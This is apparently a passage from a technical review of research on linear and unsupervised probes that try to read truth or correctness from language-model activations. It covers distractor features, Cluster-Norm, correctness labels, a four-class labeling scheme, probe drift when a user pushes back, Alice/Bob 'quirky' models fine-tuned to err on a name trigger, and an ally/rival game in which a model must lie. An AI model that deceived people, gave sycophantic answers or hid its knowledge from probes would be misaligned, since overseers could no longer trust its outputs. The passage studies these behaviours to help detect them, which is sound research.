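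Another possibility is that the probes tracked the answer a model should expect next, which is Alice's because everyone copies her. These explanations make the same predictions for every prompt in the experiment, so its results cannot distinguish between them. New prompts could do so. Writing "Alice loved it" would express her opinion without the word "positive", and telling the model that everyone contradicts Alice would separate her opinion from the expected answer.

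### An opinion the prompt only implies

The third experiment does not use the repeated word. The task is to identify which of two topics a text is about, and each prompt starts with three examples that Alice has answered. In the modified version, she answers correctly unless the text is about a company, in which case she chooses the wrong topic because she dislikes capitalism. The probes then classify a new text on which she has given no opinion. Half of the new texts are about companies, and the rest cover thirteen other topics.

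On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies but were accurate on the other topics. Farquhar and colleagues set each probe's sign using only the other topics, because including companies could have reversed the sign of a probe that followed Alice. The principal component and k-means stayed accurate on companies. But plots of the activations showed four clusters, divided both by the right choice and by whether the text was about a company, and a method might split the data either way.

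This is the best evidence that an unlabeled probe can follow a character's point of view, but it comes from one model. Flan-T5 was accurate on every topic. In T5, the probes seemed to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in any of three smaller models. No CCS probe on Mistral 7B consistently gave Alice's answers. They suspect this is because a smaller model represents her opinion less prominently.

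In a more encouraging result from the failed replication, a method without truth labels followed the right answer when Mistral's output did not. When Laurito and colleagues prompted Mistral for an answer, Alice's examples lowered its accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39%. With the same examples, the top principal component was 100% accurate on the same kind of text. The output's accuracy on other topics also fell, from 98% to 62%, so the examples had made Mistral's answers less reliable in general as well as more like Alice's.

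### Three wordings of the same task

The fourth experiment uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract popular misconceptions, with no added distractor. The task is to judge whether a given answer is true or false. One version of the prompt contains only the question and answer. Another begins with instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. A third presents the same instructions as having been given to a Professor Smith.

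On Chinchilla, the unlabeled methods were inaccurate with the plain prompt and more accurate with the other two. The improvement was especially large for the principal component and k-means. The differences between prompts were less systematic on Flan-T5, and accuracy on T5 was mostly at chance with all three. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge should not be sensitive to the wording of the prompt. They add that a researcher who doesn't know the right answers has no principled way to choose among the prompts.

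The instructions may not be an irrelevant detail, though. An instruction to read a question literally can change what counts as a correct answer, particularly when the question concerns a superstition or a saying. Laurito and colleagues found many of the TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and their own results on them too variable to interpret. They therefore repeated the experiment on CommonClaim, a set of general claims, using Mistral 7B:

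| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Labeled probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the last row, a labeled probe could extract the truth equally well from all three prompts, so the instructions probably didn't give the model knowledge it had lacked. They seem to have made truth more prominent, which matters only for a method that finds features by their prominence.

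### Do CCS and principal components find the same thing?

The fifth experiment compares the predictions of CCS and the top principal component, question by question. If two methods are each 80% accurate and make independent errors, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. For every combination of model and dataset, Farquhar and colleagues found more agreement than independent errors would produce. They conclude that the consistency rule, which principal component analysis ignores, has little effect.

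However, the two methods would probably agree more often than independent methods regardless of what they had learned, because they use the same activations and some questions are harder than others for any method. Schouten and Bloem's experiments with the separate losses are stronger evidence that the consistency rule matters little.

### Distractors in more realistic data

These results may depend on contrived prompts. Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of features with Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the methods had to choose the correct solution to a school math problem from two options, one of which the researchers had altered at random. When a character in the prompt agreed with the altered solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense changed it by less than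 2. So a random feature does not automatically displace truth, and the harm it does seems to depend on how prominent it is to the model.

Canavan and colleagues also used data that already contained competing features. LIAR is a collection of political statements with one label for factual correctness and another, uncorrelated with the first, for political stance. With a prompt about correctness, almost every method's answers matched political stance better than correctness. On comments from news sites, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even with a prompt about sexual explicitness.

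One of the methods that failed in both cases was a labeled probe. Canavan and colleagues had trained it on number comparisons, hoping it would generalize to harder tasks. That data contains no politics or insults, so the probe could not learn from the labels to ignore them. The labeled probe in the Banana experiment had an easier task because its training data included the distractor, which varied independently of truth.

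Some distractors are more mundane than politics but just as harmful. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a project summary by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), attributes part of the poor performance on Bash commands to features such as length, even when the training examples were half safe and half malicious. Schouten and Bloem found cases in the standard datasets too. On RTE, a textual implication dataset, the top principal component in Llama 2 7B was 49% accurate and the second 68%.

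### Centering each group separately

Laurito and colleagues proposed Cluster-Norm, a method intended to find and remove the distractor before training the probe. It first averages the activations of the two copies in each pair. This cancels every term containing s in the earlier formula, leaving c + b·w. The average therefore still depends on whether the prompt contained "Banana" or "Shed", but not on which copy was true.

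A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, without a preset number of groups. Within each group, Cluster-Norm separately centers and rescales the "positive" copies and the "negative" copies. In a group of Banana prompts, b is always +1, so the difference between copies is 2y + 2r·t + 2v. Both y and v are the same for every pair in the group, so centering removes them. This leaves only 2r·t, apart from the effect of any imbalance in the answers.

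On Mistral 7B, this improved the accuracy on film reviews as follows:

| Distractor and method | Ordinary centering | Cluster-Norm | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words, top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion, CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion, top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues used ordinary centering on the test data, so the probes had to work without the clusters. For random words, Cluster-Norm closed more than half of the gap between the unlabeled and labeled probes, and it usually helped in the five other models they tested.

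The gain with Alice's opinion is harder to interpret. With ordinary centering, most CCS probes on Mistral were near chance on the reviews, but only a few of them tracked Alice's opinion. Across the six models, Cluster-Norm also tended to help when the prompts didn't mention her, so some of the improvement must come from something other than removing her opinion. In one model, Phi-2, Cluster-Norm made the probes worse.

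The method can remove only distractors that sort the pair averages into recognizable groups. "Banana" and "Shed" do this well. Length may not, because it varies gradually. A feature that affected the activations only in combination with the answer would not do so either, since w would then be zero.

It could also remove truth by accident. The average of a pair still reflects whether the review is favorable. If the algorithm put most of the favorable reviews in one group, nearly all the right answers in that group would be "positive", which is the imbalance that makes centering erase truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about the right answer, but say this seems to hold in practice.

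A simulated character's beliefs are a more serious problem. Alice's stated opinion creates two groups because it comes in two fixed phrases. Suppose instead that every prompt asks how a conspiracy theorist would answer. The character is the same throughout, so there may be no groups to find. Let k be +1 if the theorist would say "yes" and −1 if "no". The theorist's opinion then adds sk·u to the activation, for some direction u. This has the same form as the truth term, sr·t, so nothing in Cluster-Norm would make it remove one and keep the other.

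Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge. Applying it changed no method's accuracy by more than one percentage point with the three wordings of the CommonClaim prompt. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on some of their own data and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

### Few belief-like features, or many?

In a December 2022 essay, Burns accepted that truth might not be the only feature that behaves like a belief. But he expected such features to be few enough that researchers could list them all and work out which one represented what the model itself knows. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model trained to predict internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, as well as various superstitions. They also doubt that stricter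 consistency rules would help much, because a simulated person's beliefs can satisfy those rules too.

Nobody has counted the features that can be more prominent than truth. Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalues come closest to a count, but the directions that stand out depend on the prompts. For example, Alice's opinion can't appear in a dataset that never mentions her, so finding few such features in one dataset does not show that the model has few.

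The number of candidates may matter less than either side suggests. If there were 1,000 candidates and each question with a known answer ruled out half of those remaining, ten questions would be enough. It is harder to separate two candidates that agree on every question people can answer, such as the model's own view and its prediction of what a careful expert would say. Known answers could never distinguish those two, even if they were the only candidates. Testing which one the model uses might help, but a model that is imitating an expert presumably uses the expert's beliefs as well.

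Canavan and colleagues tested a modest version of Burns's idea by combining up to 256 principal components instead of using only the first. They weighted each component either by its agreement with the others or by how well it ranked labeled number comparisons. Unlike every other method, these combinations did not track political stance on LIAR, but they still tended to track toxicity on the news comments.

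## Correctness labels on the model's own answers

Correctness labels record whether an answer the model wrote in its own words is right. In the designs described so far, people or templates supplied the text, and some of it concerned facts the model had never learned. A probe trained on correctness labels detects errors in the model's own output, which is often what people want from a truth probe in practice. But the researcher gives up control over the examples. A model's right answers come mostly from questions that are easy for it, and they tend to be shorter and more confident than its wrong ones, so a probe could predict the label from any of these properties.

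### Turning an answer into a label

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models answer questions from ten datasets in free form. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut might reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and keep going. The researchers compared each reply with a reference answer, mostly by automatic rules, and left out refusals, which are easy to spot.

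The rule for comparing an answer with the reference can make the label depend on wording. ROUGE, a common rule, scores the overlap between the words of the two, so any words an answer adds lower its score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answers of more than 100 tokens from Mistral 7B consistently fell below the usual ROUGE cutoff, whether or not they were right. A rule that only checks whether the reply contains the reference answer can accept wrong replies. For example, when the right answer is Edward Hopper, such a rule accepts "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" (Tran, 2026, *Not One Belief*). Language models used as judges agree with human labels much better than ROUGE does, although they also make mistakes.

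### Predicting the label before there is an answer

Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes at several positions in the text. One was the end of the question, where the model had not yet written anything. Another was the "exact answer", meaning the words that make the reply right or wrong, such as "Hartford". For comparison, they also scored each reply by the lowest output score (logit) among the tokens of its exact answer, a simple measure of answer confidence. These are the AUROCs for two of the models:

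| What predicts the label | TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | Math, Mistral 7B | Math, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Lowest output score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe at the end of the question achieved at least three-quarters of the best probe's advantage over guessing, give or take a point. The model had not yet answered, so the probe cannot have detected whether the answer was correct. It must have detected something like how likely the model was to get the question right.

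A probe that detects only question difficulty can have a high AUROC. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then answers a hard question ten times and gets it right once. The probe gives all ten answers to the easy question the same high score and all ten answers to the hard question the same low score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and 18 are ties, which count half. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90, although it can't tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

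Comparing answers to the same question removes this advantage, as Gekhman and colleagues did when they measured hidden knowledge. Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test by sampling 30 answers to each question and using the exact-answer probe to select one. The selected answers were more accurate than the model's usual answers. On TriviaQA, the gain was small where the model was usually right, but it reached 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. Neither the difficulty of the question nor the popularity of an answer can explain that result. It is probably the best evidence in their paper that the probe detects something about the particular answer, though this could include the answer's wording.

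### Length and phrasing

*The Illusion of Progress* used a language model to judge answers and found that answer length alone predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for Mistral 7B. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because the model elaborates to keep a false claim coherent, or because one mistake leads to others. An established error detector, which measures how consistent a model's activations are across several answers, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A method can therefore appear to read a model's internal state when counting words would detect errors nearly as well.

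Longer answers also tend to have lower confidence. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured a model's confidence at the first token of an answer and found correlations with answer length between −0.11 and −0.25. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things, the correlation almost disappeared when right and wrong answers were considered separately. On TriviaQA, correlations of about −0.17 remained for two of the three models. A probe trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can use even correlations this weak.

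Phrasing matters most when it changes from one dataset to another. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, counted how often models asked for clarification instead of answering, for example because two people share a name. Llama 3.2 3B did this in about 1% of its replies on TriviaQA but 22% on PopQA. Their matching rule labeled all these replies wrong, though a request for clarification is not a factual error. A probe trained on TriviaQA would have had little chance to learn this label because its training data would have contained few such replies.

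### Confidence and weak transfer

If a probe relies on such cues, it should do worse on a dataset where the cues differ. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, though the researchers counted a probe that ranked everything backwards as a success. When they subtracted the AUROC of the model's output scores on the same data, most of the apparent transfer disappeared. On a new dataset, a probe rarely did better than using the lowest output score in the exact answer, which requires no training.

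The exceptions were datasets that required similar skills. Probes carried over among sets of factual questions, and among sets that required common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific ways of encoding truthfulness. The results would also fit a simpler account, in which the probes detect answer confidence, which carries over widely, along with cues specific to each kind of task.

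Another of their experiments suggests that uncertainty is much easier to detect than confident error. They sorted TriviaQA questions by how the model behaved over 30 attempts, and trained probes to recognize each kind of behavior from a single answer. Across the four models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but between 0.59 and 0.67 for questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. These repeated errors, which a confidence measure would miss, were also the hardest to recognize from the activations.

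### The four-class scheme

Bhandari and colleagues set out to remove the cues in the answer by changing the label. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA training questions from three small instruction-tuned models. After each answer they appended "True" or "False", an idea that comes from contrast pairs, and trained the probe on the activation at that word. The label is 1 if the appended word agrees with the answer's correctness and 0 if it does not:

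| | "True" appended | "False" appended |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

They balanced the data so that all four cases were equally common. Right and wrong answers each have a label of 1 half the time, so nothing about the question or answer alone, including the answer's length and how hesitant it sounds, predicts the label. The appended word alone doesn't predict it either, so a probe has to use the word together with the question and answer.

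The main probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. Bhandari and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained in the conventional way, on the last token of the answer with a right-or-wrong label. They trained both kinds only on TriviaQA, then tested them without further training on PopQA and HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers. The middle column of results shows linear discriminant analysis, their strongest linear probe on TriviaQA. This is the same covariance-corrected difference of means that Marks and Tegmark used.

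| Model and test set | Four-class, network | Four-class, linear | Conventional, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.654 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.610 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.642 |
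| Qwen2.5 3B, TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.643 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

The four-class probe did better than the conventional probe in five of the six transfer tests. On TriviaQA itself, it did slightly worse on Gemma and clearly worse on Llama. Bhandari and colleagues think the conventional probe had learned cues specific to TriviaQA, which raised its score there but failed on other datasets. The Gemma results fit this explanation well, since the conventional probe's score fell by 0.115 from TriviaQA to HaluEval, while the four-class probe's fell by 0.014.

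Qwen fits this pattern less well. Its conventional probe already scored more than 0.1 below the other probe on TriviaQA, and its score barely dropped on HaluEval. It seems more likely that the probe was poor overall than that it had learned the wrong cues.

### Labels, positions and test sets

The two designs differ in probe position as well as labels. The four-class probe reads the appended word, and the conventional one reads the end of the answer. Position can matter a great deal. When Orgad and colleagues moved the probe from the end of Mistral's reply to the exact answer on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the labels unchanged, which is more than the largest transfer gain in the table above. Processing an appended "True" also gives the model an extra step in which to compare the finished answer with its stored knowledge.

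The test sets also differed. Every answer appears twice in a four-class test, once with each word, so Gemma's 1,712 HaluEval examples come from 856 answers. The conventional probe's test used 2,572 answers. For Llama on PopQA, the four-class test used 710 answers and the conventional test used 2,883. Some of the gap between the designs may come from which answers were in each test.

Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge the difference in position and suggest training a conventional probe at the appended word, which would isolate the effect of the labels. They also tried their four-class probes at the end of the answer, with no word appended. The network still reached 0.703 on Gemma, but on the other two models it did not do significantly better than chance. A model can't represent whether an answer agrees with the next word before that word appears, so these results need not count against the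 scheme. However, anyone using such a probe may have to append the word every time.

### Can a probe put the answer-only cues back together?

The label in this scheme is an exclusive-or because it depends on whether two things match, and neither predicts it alone. A neural network can compute an exclusive-or, and if it does, the balancing no longer protects against cues in the answer.

Suppose a model has given 200 answers, of these lengths:

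| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 70 | 20 |
| Long | 30 | 80 |

A conventional probe that labels short answers correct and long ones incorrect is accurate on 150 of 200 answers, or 75%. Length alone gives only 50% accuracy on the 400 examples in the four-class scheme, but a probe that combines length with the word after the answer still reaches 75%. It predicts 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long answer followed by "False", and 0 otherwise. It classifies the same 150 answers correctly with either word, so it is accurate on 300 of the 400 examples.

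The same holds for any cue. Let c be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, let t be +1 for "True" and −1 for "False", and let k be +1 or −1 according to the cue. The four-class label corresponds to the product ct. If k equals c for 75% of answers, then kt equals ct for the same 75%. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be computing such a product and may therefore still be open to confounds.

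A linear probe can detect whether the appended word matches the answer's correctness only if the model has already combined the answer with the word. Suppose instead that the activation is simply the sum of a part that depends on the answer and a part, t·y, that depends on the word, where y is +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". Changing "False" to "True" then changes every example's score by the same amount, 2w·t, where w holds the probe's weights. But the score should rise after a right answer and fall after a wrong one, so any gain on one group is an equal loss on the other.

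This makes the linear column more informative. The linear four-class probe also beat the conventional network in five of the six transfer tests, losing only on Llama with HaluEval. Three of the five margins were 0.02 or less, and the differences in position and test set still apply. But the result is harder to attribute to the probe's own computation, and it suggests that these models represent some kind of match between an answer and a following "True" or "False".

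The probe could be detecting a combination other than the match between the appended word and correctness. The "Banana" experiments showed that models sometimes encode combinations that seem to have no purpose, so a model might also combine length with the appended word. How strongly models encode such combinations is uncertain. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes probes that detected each of two features with over 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% by computing a plain "or", which differs from the exclusive-or in only one of the four cases. If incidental combinations are usually that weak, length is fairly unlikely to mislead a linear four-class probe. That reasoning doesn't extend to confidence, because a model has an obvious reason to combine confidence with the appended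 word.

### Why the crossing leaves confidence in

After a high-confidence answer, a model may well assign a higher probability to "True" than to "False", and after a low-confidence answer it may do the reverse. The activation at the appended word could then reflect whether that word was the more probable one. In the notation above, with k now standing for confidence, the model itself would have computed kt, so even a linear probe could read it.

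If 80 of 100 confident answers are right and 60 of 100 doubtful ones are wrong, such a probe classifies 70% of the four-class examples correctly without detecting correctness. Balancing the four cases does not prevent this, because the scheme crosses correctness with the appended word but leaves confidence and correctness as closely related as before.

This route could account for scores like those in the table, since models' own judgments of their answers give roughly similar results. Researchers can ask a model whether its answer is true and record the probability it gives to "True". On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama 3 8B from this probability, and Tran obtained 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B. The four-class networks scored between 0.69 and 0.76 on TriviaQA. The comparison is rough because Orgad and colleagues and Tran used different and mostly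 larger models, but Bhandari and colleagues report only probes as baselines. Comparing the four-class probe with the probability of "True" in the same model would show how much the probe adds.

A stricter design would also cross confidence with correctness, using equal numbers of confident right answers, confident wrong ones, doubtful right ones and doubtful wrong ones, each followed by both words. Confident errors may be scarce, and the researcher would have to choose a measure of confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests this choice matters. According to Tran's summary, the confidence that models stated in words was a better predictor of whether they would later commit to an answer than of whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. The two kinds of confidence have partly different directions in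 Gemma 4 31B, and the study isolates each by subtracting its component along the other.

### Holding correctness fixed

Looking only at correct answers is one way to study confidence apart from correctness. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They compared two groups of 25 correctly answered questions, one in which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and one in which it barely did. Because every answer was correct, correctness can't explain the difference between the two groups' average activations.

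Adding this direction to the activations made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often. So right answers vary along a direction that affects whether the model commits to them. A probe trained on ordinary correctness labels could pick up that direction, because committed answers are right more often. But Kumaran and colleagues built the direction partly from the probability of abstaining, so it may encode the decision to abstain as well as the confidence behind that decision.

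The opposite test is to hold confidence roughly fixed and check whether a probe can still rank answers by correctness. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* comes close to this, but it uses written statements instead of the model's own answers.

### Accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. They asked models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer each question 50 times and, in separate prompts, to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were of answering correctly, without giving an answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so they were almost at right angles.

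That is good evidence that the accuracy probe is not just detecting the number the model is about to state. It is weaker evidence about the confidence at issue in the four-class scheme, because Miao and Ungar read the activations before the model answered, and their target was accuracy on a question over many attempts. They therefore separated stated confidence from something closer to the question's difficulty than to the correctness of a particular answer.

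A small cosine between two probe directions is also fairly weak evidence that the probes detect different properties. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Probes at right angles can still detect the same property, as Roger's 20 CCS probes may have done. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each property and found average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random sets.

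Subtracting average activations instead of fitting probes changed the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions. It rose to +0.26 with prompts that asked only for a rating, and fell as low as −0.63 with prompts that asked for a rating and a solution together. The relationship between confidence and accuracy seems to depend on both the prompt and the method, so a researcher who separates them in one setting can't assume they will stay separate in another.

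### When the user pushes back

Tran trained a correctness probe on a model's first answers to short factual questions. Tran then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the model's later answers after a simulated user asked again, agreed, or proposed a different answer. If the probe tracked truth, its score would rise when a wrong answer became right, fall when a right answer became wrong, and stay the same when a wrong answer stayed wrong.

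On Qwen2.5 7B, the first two happened but the third did not. When the user merely asked again and the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.32 on questions left out of the probe's training. The score rose just as much when the model repeated its answer word for word. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not that answer is true.

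After the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe became worse at ranking true answers above false ones, and its AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649. A general upward drift in the second round of answers could produce the same three results even if the probe still mainly tracked truth, but a drift that affected all answers equally would not change their ranking. The model's own probability that its answer was true ranked the answers as well as before (0.852 and then 0.862). The model therefore still contained information about correctness, but the probe's fixed direction no longer captured it well.

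This may not hold for correctness probes in general. On held-out questions, scores for persistent errors also rose in Llama 3 8B, by 0.20 after a repeated question and 0.12 after agreement. They fell in Mistral 7B and Phi-4, hardly changed in Qwen2 7B, and rose or fell in Qwen2.5 14B depending on what the user wrote. Among the persistent errors, changes in probe score were only weakly related to changes in token probability, so the probe does not simply follow token probabilities.

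### Detecting an error without predicting a wrong answer

A probe can also detect a mistake in a problem without predicting whether the model's answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a mistake in an earlier step, such as a result that was one too large. Linear probes distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with AUROCs above 0.98. When one kind of mistake was left out of the training data, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91.

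The same probes could not predict which of the corrupted problems the model would get wrong because of the mistake. Their AUROCs for this were between 0.47 and 0.53 in five model setups. This is largely because Goel and colleagues trained the probes to detect corruption. Every problem in this second test was corrupted, so the training had not rewarded the probes for distinguishing between them. A probe trained on whether the model went wrong might have done better.

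The test also included few failures, because a wrong answer counted only if the model had solved the clean version, which the standard models did for 23% to 31% of the problems. But another result supports the same conclusion. When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step, the share of problems on which the probe raised an alarm fell from almost all to between 32% and 39%, but the final answers did not become more accurate.

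## Labels collected only where the truth is also the expected answer

Researchers can label answers most reliably when they can check them and the model has no reason to answer falsely. In these settings, the true answer is always the prescribed answer too, which is the perfect aliasing described earlier. But researchers usually want to use the probe in other settings, where the model might be deceiving someone and nobody can check. The true and prescribed answers differ only when a task calls for a false answer, which is when researchers most need to know whether the probe detects truth or the prescribed answer.

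Two studies directly tested probes trained only on cases where the truth is also the expected answer, and their results seem to disagree. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on truthful contexts usually still identified the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. Jayabahu found that such probes could rank false answers above true ones almost every time.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

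Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. This produced 96 "quirky" models, which answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". (The film-review experiments also used an Alice, but there the prompt stated her opinion. Here her name only triggers correct answers.)

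Bob's mistakes follow a rule. In addition problems, a model answering as Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68. It accepts a city as the capital of its region if the city is the region's largest. Bob's answers aren't always the opposite of Alice's, since both reject 23 + 45 = 61. A probe with an AUROC of 1 on the questions where they disagree follows Alice's correct answers, and a probe with an AUROC of 0 follows Bob's.

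In the main experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts containing "Alice", using Alice's answers as labels, and applied them unchanged to prompts containing "Bob". They point out that a probe trained this way could equally learn to detect the correct answer or the answer the model will give. A probe that detects the model's answer would switch to Bob's answers when the model does.

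Most of the probes trained on Alice's prompts did not follow the model's output when "Bob" replaced "Alice". Probes trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts also failed to follow the output when "Alice" replaced "Bob". So the activations seem to contain information beyond the answer the model is about to give, and a probe can give consistent answers across contexts without tracking truth.

### How much of the gap the probes recovered

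To compare probe designs, Mallen and colleagues calculated the share of a performance gap that each one recovered:

share recovered = (A − F) / (C − F)

A is the probe's AUROC at identifying correct answers in Bob's contexts. F, the floor, is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in those contexts, which is roughly what a researcher would get by trusting the model's output. C, the ceiling, is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The floor and ceiling probes both read the final layer.

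The hardest test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover (0.70 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53), or half the gap. The actual results were:

| Probe | Share recovered, all questions | Share recovered, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled contrast pairs, logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.75 |
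| Labeled contrast pairs, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Difference of means at the end of the prompt | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression at the end of the prompt | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Top principal component | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Top principal component, trained on all contexts | – | 0.36 |
| CCS, trained on all contexts | – | 0.15 |

The best result, 0.75, corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79. These averages are more reliable than the figures for single datasets, because the formula divides by the difference between the ceiling and the floor, which can be close to zero. On questions about book authors, for example, the share of the gap that CCS recovered came out as −14.59. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROCs before calculating the share.

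Labeling is only part of the reason that labeled contrast pairs outperform plain logistic regression. The contrast-pair probe also uses two activations per question, taken after an answer instead of before one. Mallen and colleagues advise caution about these results because fine-tuning trained the models to produce an answer but not to process one, so the answer's position is outside the fine-tuning distribution. The probes still worked well, but using contrast pairs on a specially trained model relies on the model processing an attached answer normally.

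### Why did CCS do worse with more data?

Researchers can train CCS on questions that nobody can check, which should be its main advantage over a labeled probe. But when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, the share it recovered fell from 0.54 to 0.15, even though they used Alice's labels to set its sign.

This is probably because any yes/no property, including Bob's answers, can satisfy the CCS loss as well as the truth does. In Alice's contexts, a probe that follows the model's answer is also right about the truth. Once the training data includes Bob's contexts, the model's answer and the truth no longer always match.

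CCS probes trained only on Alice's easy questions rarely switched to Bob's answers, and those that did well in Alice's contexts usually did well in Bob's too. Labeled probes were less predictable, since some that were accurate for Alice switched to Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a labeled method that, like CCS, tends to generalize across contexts.

That tendency depended on uniform prompts. On Mistral 7B, when each question used one of at least ten differently worded prompts, the share CCS recovered fell from 0.67 to −0.01, while the share recovered with labeled contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct raised the CCS share to 0.52.

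The quirky models are also easier cases than a model that nobody has deliberately fine-tuned. They have only two personas, one of which is always right, and a single narrow task. Mallen and colleagues think an ordinary model is unlikely to keep a separate representation of, say, Jennifer Aniston's knowledge available in most contexts. They also raise the possibility that a model never tracks truth but happens to agree with it on every question people can check. Their experiment doesn't cover this case, and labels from Alice's contexts could not reveal it.

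### A game with an ally and a rival

The game that Jayabahu used to illustrate aliasing removes the complication of partly overlapping answers, since the model should tell allies the truth and rivals the exact opposite. In each round, the system prompt states the secret bit, and the model must reply with one of two letters, using a code that changes every round, such as "L if the value is 0, K if it is 1". Each round has four labels. If the secret bit is 1 and the code is the one just given, they are:

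| Label | What it records | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The prescribed answer, as a bit | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The bit the model's actual reply stands for | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Changing the code makes the token label vary independently of the prescribed answer, so a probe for one cannot work by detecting the other. But truth and action still always match in ally rounds and are always opposite in rival rounds.

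### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

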